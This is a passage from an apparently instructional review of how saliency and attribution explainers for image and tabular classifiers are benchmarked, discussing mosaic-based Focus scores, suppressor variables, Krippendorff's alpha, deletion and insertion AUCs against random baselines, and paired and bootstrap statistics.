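Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, get a partly known answer from ordinary photographs. They join four pictures into a 2 × 2 mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and ask the explainer why the mosaic belongs to the target class. The Focus score is the share of positive importance that falls on the right pictures:

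$$F(m)=\frac{R(\mathrm{img}_1)+R(\mathrm{img}_2)}{R(m)},$$

where $R$ adds up the positive importance within an area, $\mathrm{img}_1$ and $\mathrm{img}_2$ are the two target pictures, and $m$ is the whole mosaic. An uninformative map scores 0.5, because the target pictures fill half of the mosaic. Nothing is covered or removed, so only the seams look unusual to the network.

The table gives average scores for two datasets, one of cats and dogs and one of museum artworks that the network sorts by medium. AlexNet is an older and less accurate network than ResNet18.

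| Task and network | Grad-CAM | LIME | LRP | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, AlexNet | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Artworks, AlexNet | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Artworks, ResNet18 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Grad-CAM and LRP did well throughout, while LIME matched them on cats and dogs but fell behind on the artworks. Its score there also varied widely between mosaics, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.28. Arias-Duart and colleagues kept only LIME's top five superpixels but used all the positive values of the other explainers. With only five superpixels, one misplaced superpixel changes the score a lot. The comparison did not include SHAP.

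Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad may score near chance partly because Focus discards negative values. If a map has strong positive and negative values side by side in the wrong pictures, they may nearly cancel out, but Focus counts only the positive ones.

The Focus score depends on the network, as it should. Grad-CAM's average on cats and dogs fell from 0.94 to 0.49 when Arias-Duart and colleagues replaced a trained VGG16 with one with random weights. But Focus only loosely tests where the evidence is, because a map that marks the grass behind a cat scores as well as one that marks the cat.

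A low Focus score can also result from the network rather than the explanation method. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM placed part of the importance for "peacock" on the round shield on an iguana's cheek, and the score was 0.49. The shield resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers, so the network may have used it as evidence. If so, the map was accurate despite its low score. In another mosaic, a classroom without tables seemed to give the network little evidence for "classroom". Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to look for biases in a network.

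The Focus score can be the same whether the explainer highlights the wrong region or the network itself mistakes the iguana's cheek for part of a peacock. Covering the cheek and checking whether the "peacock" score falls would help to distinguish these cases, but it would bring back the problem of choosing what to replace the covered pixels with. Focus scores also tend to be higher for more accurate networks, so they are best suited to comparing explainers on the same network.

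### Features that only cancel noise

A benchmark designer also has to decide whether a suppressor variable, which helps the classifier but has nothing to do with the class, belongs in the right answer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate the problem with two features:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta .$$

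The class $z$ is 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is random noise unrelated to it. Guessing the class from $x_2$ alone is no better than chance, but the classifier $f=x_1-x_2$ is always right because the noise cancels and leaves $z$.

LIME and SHAP both give $x_2$ importance. If $z=1$ and $\eta=2$, the input is (3, 2), and the SHAP values are 3 and −2 when the average value, 0, is used as the replacement. Keeping only the largest values would not reliably remove the suppressor. If $x_2$ recorded the noise at a third of its size, the classifier would have to give it a weight of −3, three times the size of the weight on $x_1$.

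Removal tests give an explainer a higher score for marking the suppressor $x_2$. Wilming and colleagues analyse a version of pixel flipping that sets a feature's weight to zero and measures how much the squared error rises. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the error rises by 5 when $x_1$ is removed and by 4 when $x_2$ is removed, so $x_2$ looks almost as important as $x_1$, the feature that contains information about the class.

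The same happens with insertion. Add a third feature, $x_3$, that the classifier ignores, assume normally distributed noise, and track accuracy as the features return:

| Order | None | One feature | Two features | All | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 50% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 0.81 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 50% | 69% | 69% | 100% | 0.71 |

An explainer that gives zero importance to everything unrelated to the class cannot distinguish $x_2$ from $x_3$, so it orders them randomly and scores worse on average.

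Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this reward a mistake. They argue that people assume an important feature is related to the class, and that the usual purposes of explanations depend on this. A doctor may reject a good model because its map marks something unrelated to the disease. An auditor may conclude that a hiring model discriminates because it gives weight to an applicant's sex, when it may be using sex only to remove an irrelevant influence from another feature. In photographs, lighting, weather or an object in front of the target could be suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) built a benchmark on this view, and many popular explainers did poorly on it.

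Other researchers define the task as describing the model. Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it marks the features that influence the output, and Sarpong and Commey ask whether it reflects what the model does. By these definitions, it is correct to mark $x_2$ as important, because the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 69% without it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs a list of everything the model uses, but they object to treating that list as an answer to the doctor's or the auditor's question.

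Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to use a feature. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always contain the same noise, so when the noise increases, both features rise together and the output stays the same. The output is therefore statistically independent of $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has a weight of −1. A removal test changes $x_2$ alone and leaves its noise in $x_1$, a combination that never occurs in the data.

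Rewarding $x_2$ seems right for a score meant to measure faithfulness to the classifier, since a description of $f$ that leaves out $x_2$ is wrong. But neither the map nor a good removal score is evidence that $x_2$ is related to the class. Testing that requires looking at the data as well. One method does this by using the covariance between each feature and the classifier's output, which gives $x_2$ exactly zero because $\eta$ and $z$ are unrelated.

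### Damaging explanations on purpose

Researchers can also test a score without knowing the correct explanation, as long as one explanation is clearly worse than another. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, created such pairs by damaging explanations. They used 13 tabular datasets, four types of model and four explainers, including LIME and SHAP, and turned each explanation into curves showing how each feature's value affects the prediction. They then added noise of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's spread. In the harshest version, they shuffled the curve's values, so the effects kept their sizes but were matched to the wrong feature values.

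They tested five established scores, including faithfulness correlation and infidelity, which compare predicted with actual changes in the output. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity and sparseness measure how far the importance is concentrated on a few features. The table shows how often each score preferred the intact explanation, where guessing would give 0.5:

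| Score | Noise, 0.5 | Noise, 2 | Shuffled | Average of all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity tracked the known order. Selbæk and Hammer's own score measures how well the curves can rebuild the model's predictions on new data. It averaged 0.967, and they do not claim that it beats faithfulness correlation.

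Infidelity detected the noise but usually gave the better score to the shuffled explanation, the case Selbæk and Hammer consider most important. They suggest that infidelity mainly tests the sizes of the effects, which shuffling preserves. That would explain a result near 0.5 better than the actual 0.347, so something else may be involved.

Complexity and sparseness scores were better for damaged explanations than for intact ones at every level of damage. Noise tends to inflate the importance of a few features by chance, which makes the explanation more concentrated and improves both scores. Neither score is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them next to scores that are, and readers may assume that a better score means a better explanation.

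Selbæk and Hammer caution that their test damages curves, while some scores use importance numbers derived from them. Damaging those numbers directly might rank the scores differently. They are more certain of the failures than the successes, because a score that rates a shuffled explanation higher cannot be measuring faithfulness. Max-sensitivity's good result needs particular care, because a stability score should detect the jaggedness that noise adds to curves but could still pass a smooth explanation that is completely wrong.

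The test did not include images, insertion AUC or deletion AUC. It also only required a score to distinguish an explanation from a damaged copy, which is easier than choosing between intact LIME and SHAP explanations, as a benchmark requires.

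## Whether a ranking carries over to other images, models and datasets

A benchmark ranks explainers on particular pictures and a particular classifier, but people want to apply the ranking to others. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied this with methods from psychological testing, where researchers also lack an answer key. They treat each picture as a rater who ranks the explainers, and check three kinds of agreement:

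- whether different pictures put the explainers in the same order
- whether different explainers score well on the same pictures
- whether different scores of one explainer rise and fall together from picture to picture

A good score must rank explainers consistently across images, but a consistent score can still be wrong. For example, a score that ranked explainers alphabetically would give the same order for every image.

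### Krippendorff's alpha

The measure for the first kind of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the pictures and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For complete rankings without ties, both are averages of squared differences between ranks. Suppose four pictures rank three explainers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
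| Picture 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Picture 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Picture 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Picture 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For X, three of the six pairs of pictures differ by one rank and the rest agree, so the average squared difference is 0.5. It is 1.33 for Y and 0.5 for Z, and the mean of the three is $D_o=0.78$. The average squared difference over all pairs of the twelve ranks in the table is $D_e=1.45$, so alpha is 0.47. X ranks above Z on all four pictures, so some comparisons can be consistent even when alpha is moderate. With many pictures, alpha is close to the average rank correlation between two pictures' rankings.

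Tomsett and colleagues used one small convolutional network and the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. They compared the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Deep SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), with an edge filter as a control. Two of their scores remove up to 100 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important. The other changes single pixels and correlates the falls in the class score with the importance numbers. These are the alphas:

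| Score | Average colour, with edge filter | Average colour, without | Random colours, with edge filter | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Researchers often call an alpha below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. Even that value is partly due to the edge filter, which ranks low on most images. Adding an obviously bad explainer to a benchmark raises the agreement but doesn't help anyone choose between the good ones.

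The average score over a large new set of pictures can be very predictable even when scores on single pictures are not. Tomsett and colleagues' conclusion that average scores are an unreliable guide to future pictures therefore holds for single pictures, but not necessarily for large sets. If one explainer beats another on 55% of pictures, alpha for the two is only about 0.01, yet 10,000 pictures are enough to measure the 55% to within one percentage point. Such a result is useful to a developer choosing an explainer for a whole system, but almost useless to a doctor looking at one scan.

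The two removal orders gave nearly opposite rankings. When the most important pixels were removed first, Gradient × Input did best if the average colour replaced them, and Deep SHAP did best if random colours did. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best, although the edge filter does not use the network. Both give low importance to large areas of even colour, which a classifier usually doesn't need.

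The two removal scores for the same explainer also agreed poorly across pictures. Their correlation ranged from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for Deep SHAP, and even 0.77 may not show agreement, because a large fall in the class score is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scores before correlating them, Deep SHAP did well on one test mainly for pictures on which it did badly on the other. Some pictures probably lose their class score quickly whichever pixels are removed.

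### Agreement on mosaics

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same checks to scores based on the mosaics of Arias-Duart and colleagues. One is precision, another name for the Focus score. Another is sensitivity, the share of the importance within the target pictures that is positive rather than negative. They compared eight explainers on precision, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM, but only the four with negative values on sensitivity. The alphas were:

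| Mosaics | Precision, ResNet50 | Precision, VGG11 | Sensitivity, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Two similar dog breeds | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

The alpha of 0.71 on 10,000 ImageNet mosaics is much higher than any that Tomsett and colleagues found, but the ranking still did not carry over from the ResNet50 to the VGG11. LIME had the best average precision on the ResNet50 but only the fifth best on the VGG11, where Grad-CAM led. Differences between the classifiers may explain part of this change, since the ResNet50 put the target class first for 63% of the mosaics and the VGG11 for 35%.

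Fresz and colleagues treat the higher alphas of sensitivity and some other scores as evidence in favour of those scores. However, sensitivity's alpha of 0.98 for the dog breeds is suspicious, because the networks could hardly tell these breeds apart. One of the four explainers, B-cos, produces almost no negative values, so its sensitivity is close to 1 on nearly any picture. Integrated Gradients produces positive and negative values in about equal amounts, so its sensitivity stays near 0.5. The ranking can therefore be consistent across pictures even if none of the maps highlights the right evidence.

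### Meta-Rank

The Meta-Rank benchmark varies the network and the dataset as well as the images. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight explainers on six convolutional architectures and four datasets: ImageNet and sets of aerial photographs, dishes and scenes. They used 13 of the 24 possible pairs of network and dataset, each with two removal orders, for a total of 26 test cases. The explainers included Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, but not LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM itself.

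They compared the rankings of three networks on three datasets and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong:

| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

Guided Backpropagation did very well for a VGG-19 on ImageNet when the most important pixels were removed first, but came third from last for a VGG-19 on images of dishes. LRP came last for an Inception-v4 on ImageNet and did considerably better for the other two networks.

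The threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict. If one of eight explainers moves from first to fifth place and the rest keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. But near-ties between neighbours can't explain the results by themselves, because swapping all four neighbouring pairs would only lower the correlation to 0.90.

Duan and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on aerial photographs at four stages of its training, and the ranking after 200 rounds differed only slightly from those after 50, 100 and 150. The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* repeats this check with an Inception-v4 and with photographs of dishes. These snapshots share a starting point and most of their training, so the check does not show that separately trained networks would give the same ranking.

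None of the rankings from ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, correlated strongly across two combinations of network and dataset and both removal orders. For Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT, accuracy fell faster when the least important pixels were removed first than when the most important were. The supplement treats this as a contradiction in ROAD's results, but all three explainers give negative values, and Tomsett and colleagues saw something similar without ROAD. When they removed the most negative pixels first, Gradient × Input and Deep SHAP did worse than a random ordering, except on pictures where the network was less confident, where both did better.

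To get one ranking from all 26 cases, Duan and colleagues count how often each explainer beats each other one. If $P$ is the share of cases in which explainer $p$ beats explainer $q$, their scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Input × Gradient scored 2.32, Integrated Gradients 2.07 and DeepLIFT 1.08. The next three explainers scored between −0.05 and −0.26, Guided Grad-CAM −0.97 and Deconvolution −3.97. Inverting the formula converts the gap between two scores into a win rate. Input × Gradient would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases, or 14 or 15 out of 26, which could easily happen by chance. Integrated Gradients would beat DeepLIFT in 73% of cases, and only Deconvolution's last place is beyond reasonable doubt.

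The top three methods all estimate how much a pixel contributes relative to some reference. A removal test with a fixed replacement value gives higher scores to methods that do this, which may matter more to their ranking than their individual merits. Averaging over the 26 cases does not remove this bias, because all of them share it.

### Datasets that disagree and scores that repeat each other

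Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on one of their eight image datasets do not necessarily apply to another. On some datasets, Deep SHAP did no better than DeepLIFT, which requires less computation. They recommend that users run a benchmark on their own data and model instead of relying on a published ranking.

The scores test different parts of the map. Deletion tests one end of the ranking, while Sensitivity-n tests the whole map. It removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with each set's total importance. The result is noisy on large pictures, presumably because random sets of scattered pixels all have about the same total importance. Gevaert and colleagues get a clearer signal by removing whole segments instead.

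Some scores duplicate each other. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, computed 14 scores for nine explainers and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge filter and a blob in the centre. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of maps the same way:

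| Pair of scores | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness and complexity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Maximum and average sensitivity | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so 0.97 means the two scores order only one pair of maps differently. The first pair of scores measures how concentrated a map is and the second measures how stable it is, so a benchmark that averages ranks over all its scores counts each property twice. This favours explainers with concentrated or stable maps, whether or not the maps are faithful.

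### Breast MRI with error bars

The breast MRI study showed earlier how a very dark replacement value hid the differences between explainers. Poolpol and colleagues also compared deletion with insertion, and the whole curve with its first 30%, which depends only on the patches the map ranks highest. These results use attention masking, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Ordering | Deletion | Deletion, first 30% | Insertion | Insertion, first 30% |
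|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) | 0.117 (0.108–0.127) | 0.637 (0.605–0.669) | 0.172 (0.160–0.183) |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) | 0.110 (0.103–0.118) | 0.621 (0.591–0.652) | 0.167 (0.158–0.177) |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) | 0.133 (0.123–0.143) | 0.583 (0.546–0.619) | 0.165 (0.152–0.177) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) | 0.142 (0.133–0.150) | 0.525 (0.486–0.564) | 0.136 (0.124–0.147) |
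| Random | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) | 0.173 (0.161–0.185) | 0.505 (0.471–0.539) | 0.126 (0.117–0.135) |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tie on the full deletion curve. Rollout leads on the first 30% of that curve, and Grad-CAM leads on both versions of insertion. First place also changes with the replacement value. With the darkest value in the scan, Grad-CAM leads with a score of 0.323 (0.304–0.342) against Rollout's 0.327 (0.311–0.342). With black, it trails with 0.347 (0.338–0.356) against 0.346 (0.340–0.353). The two methods' intervals overlap in all of these comparisons, so these changes in first place may be noise.

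The intervals are probably wider than they should be. Poolpol and colleagues computed an interval for each of the three classes and averaged the end points. When independent estimates are averaged, their errors partly cancel, so if the three classes are equally uncertain, the correct interval is narrower by a factor of $\sqrt3$. Rollout's lead of 0.007 on early deletion would then be at the edge of significance.

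The other differences are larger. Grad-CAM and Rollout clearly beat a random ordering everywhere in the table. Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by gradients, roughly equals HiResCAM on deletion but barely beats a random ordering on insertion.

The largest change came when Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific explainer's maps over the three classes. They did this to make the comparison fairer, because Grad-CAM and similar methods explain one class at a time, while some attention methods produce the same map for every class. Grad-CAM's deletion AUC rose from 0.336 to 0.475 (0.445–0.504), the worst of the eight methods compared, while Grad-SAM came first with 0.403 (0.386–0.420). Noise can't explain a gap this large. Much of Grad-CAM's success evidently depends on being given a specific class to explain, and that advantage is real when someone asks about one diagnosis.

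### Wafers and a random ordering

A table of explainers can't show whether any of them is better than chance. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, give a striking example. Their classifiers sort maps of silicon wafers, which show where chips failed a test, into nine classes such as "scratch" and "edge ring". They used Grad-CAM on three networks and Attention Rollout, the version without gradients, on a vision transformer called ViT-Tiny. The replacement value was zero, which stands for the background:

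| Network and explainer | Deletion AUC | Deletion AUC, random | Insertion AUC | Insertion AUC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |

Compared with the random columns, Grad-CAM's ranking of the pixels was about as useful as shuffling them. Without those columns, Grad-CAM would appear to work moderately well, and better on the ResNet than on the DenseNet. Jia and colleagues describe both results as at or above the random level. The ResNet's 0.486 is slightly below it, but the difference is too small to matter.

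A random ordering shows the lower limit of performance, and another explainer can show how much improvement was possible. RISE reached deletion AUCs between 0.091 and 0.130 on all four networks. RISE also sets pixels to zero, which helps it here, but its scores leave little doubt that the class scores depended on particular pixels that Grad-CAM missed. The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps marked nearly the same corner for every class of defect.

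The small size of the images may explain Grad-CAM's poor results. They are only 64 pixels wide, and the last stage of the Swin network reduces them to a grid of 2 × 2 cells. Standard ResNets and DenseNets shrink images by the same factor. A map with four cells can hardly outline a scratch, so these results are weak evidence about Grad-CAM on larger images.

Jia and colleagues also tested networks on MVTec AD, a set of larger photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects. The order of Grad-CAM and RISE reversed on deletion:

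| Network | Wafers, Grad-CAM | Wafers, RISE | MVTec, Grad-CAM | MVTec, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |

On insertion, RISE still beat Grad-CAM on the ResNet and the Swin network. A deletion AUC of 0.938 means that the class score stayed high until nearly all the pixels had been deleted. All the scored images had defects, so the network may have classified the blacked-out areas as defects too. Deleting pixels in random order would help to check this, but the study doesn't report that test for MVTec.

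When a blur replaced the zeros on the wafers, Attention Rollout's deletion AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on the ResNet had the best score, 0.559. The paper gives no chance score for the blur test either, so it is unknown whether 0.559 beats chance.

### Raw AUCs from different classifiers

Suppose one map has a deletion AUC of 0.40 on its classifier, and another has 0.25 on a different classifier. If random orderings get 0.60 and 0.27 on those classifiers, the first map explains its classifier far better, even though its AUC is worse. The random AUCs differ because some classifiers are more confident on the full image or less affected by missing pixels.

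On the wafers, the random areas are close together, so subtracting them doesn't change the raw order. Attention Rollout improves on chance by 0.259, Grad-CAM on the Swin network by 0.035 and Grad-CAM on the ResNet by 0.012. Subtraction is only a partial solution, because a classifier with a low random area leaves less room for improvement. The in-domain score of Hesse and colleagues avoids this problem by using rank correlations within each image.

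The mix of classes matters in the same way. For Grad-CAM on the DenseNet, the average deletion AUC was 0.151 for wafers with defects almost everywhere and 0.873 for wafers without a defect pattern. Removing chips from a wafer without a pattern is unlikely to change the network's answer. Jia and colleagues used equal numbers from every class, but about 85% of the labelled wafers have no pattern. If they had kept that proportion and used equal numbers from each defect class, Attention Rollout's average over three training runs would be about 0.53 instead of 0.21.

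### Paired differences

Pictures differ much more from one another than explainers do, so comparing separate averages wastes information. Suppose two explainers have these deletion AUCs on five pictures:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Y | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Y − X | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

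When two explainers have explained the same pictures, overlapping intervals are not evidence that they are equal. The separate 95% intervals for explainers X and Y overlap almost entirely, running from 0.13 to 0.75 for X and from 0.16 to 0.80 for Y. But X scores better than Y on every picture, and the interval for the average difference runs from 0.028 to 0.052.

If both explainers' scores have a standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$ across $n$ pictures, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is about

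$$1.96\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}} .$$

Pairing helps more when the correlation is higher. Tomsett and colleagues found average correlations between explainers of 0.47 to 0.67 when the most important pixels were removed first, so 0.6 is a reasonable guess. On the wafers, $s$ was about 0.27 and $n$ was 198, so with that correlation the margin is about 0.034. The gap of 0.012 between Grad-CAM and a random ordering on the ResNet is well inside the margin, and would still be inside it if the correlation were 0.9. The gap of 0.036 on the DenseNet is borderline, so Grad-CAM may really have done worse than a random ordering there. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 2,200 wafers.

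Using only one random ordering per picture adds noise. Tomsett and colleagues averaged 100 random orderings per picture. LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE also depend on random samples, so a careful comparison includes more than one run of each.

### Resampling

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a particular distribution:

1. Draw $n$ pictures at random from the $n$ test pictures, allowing repeats.
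2. Keep both explainers' scores for each drawn picture and average the differences.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The same draws can show how often each explainer ranks first, which is more informative than the ranking alone. If several images come from one patient or production batch, they are not independent evidence, so the program should draw all the images from that patient or batch together.

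Comparing many explainers also produces false positives. Eight explainers form 28 pairs, and if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would give one or two "significant" differences on average. When comparing scores, Stassin and colleagues guard against this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows.

### Training seeds

Testing on more images makes a ranking more certain for one trained network, but it doesn't show whether the ranking holds for another network of the same design that started from different random weights. A company that wants to explain the one classifier it uses doesn't need to know that, but researchers who recommend an explainer for ResNets in general do.

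Jia and colleagues trained each design three times and pooled 594 measurements per design for their bootstrap. They acknowledge that the resulting intervals describe the pictures and do not fully cover the differences between training runs. Treating each run as one observation is a simple alternative. On ViT-Tiny, they compared full Attention Rollout with the attention of the last layer alone:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
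|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.188 | 0.211 |
| Last layer only | 0.340 | 0.401 | 0.359 | 0.367 |
| Difference | 0.119 | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.156 |

If the study lists the runs in the same order for both explainers, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.08 to 0.24. Three networks are enough to establish a gap this large.

Three runs are not enough to establish a small difference. Grad-CAM's average deletion AUC was 0.494 on the ResNets and 0.526 on the DenseNets. In one run the two scores were 0.512 and 0.514, although Jia and colleagues call the order of the designs unambiguous in every run. The 95% interval for the average difference across the three runs is about −0.04 to 0.10, so a fourth pair of networks could easily show the opposite order.
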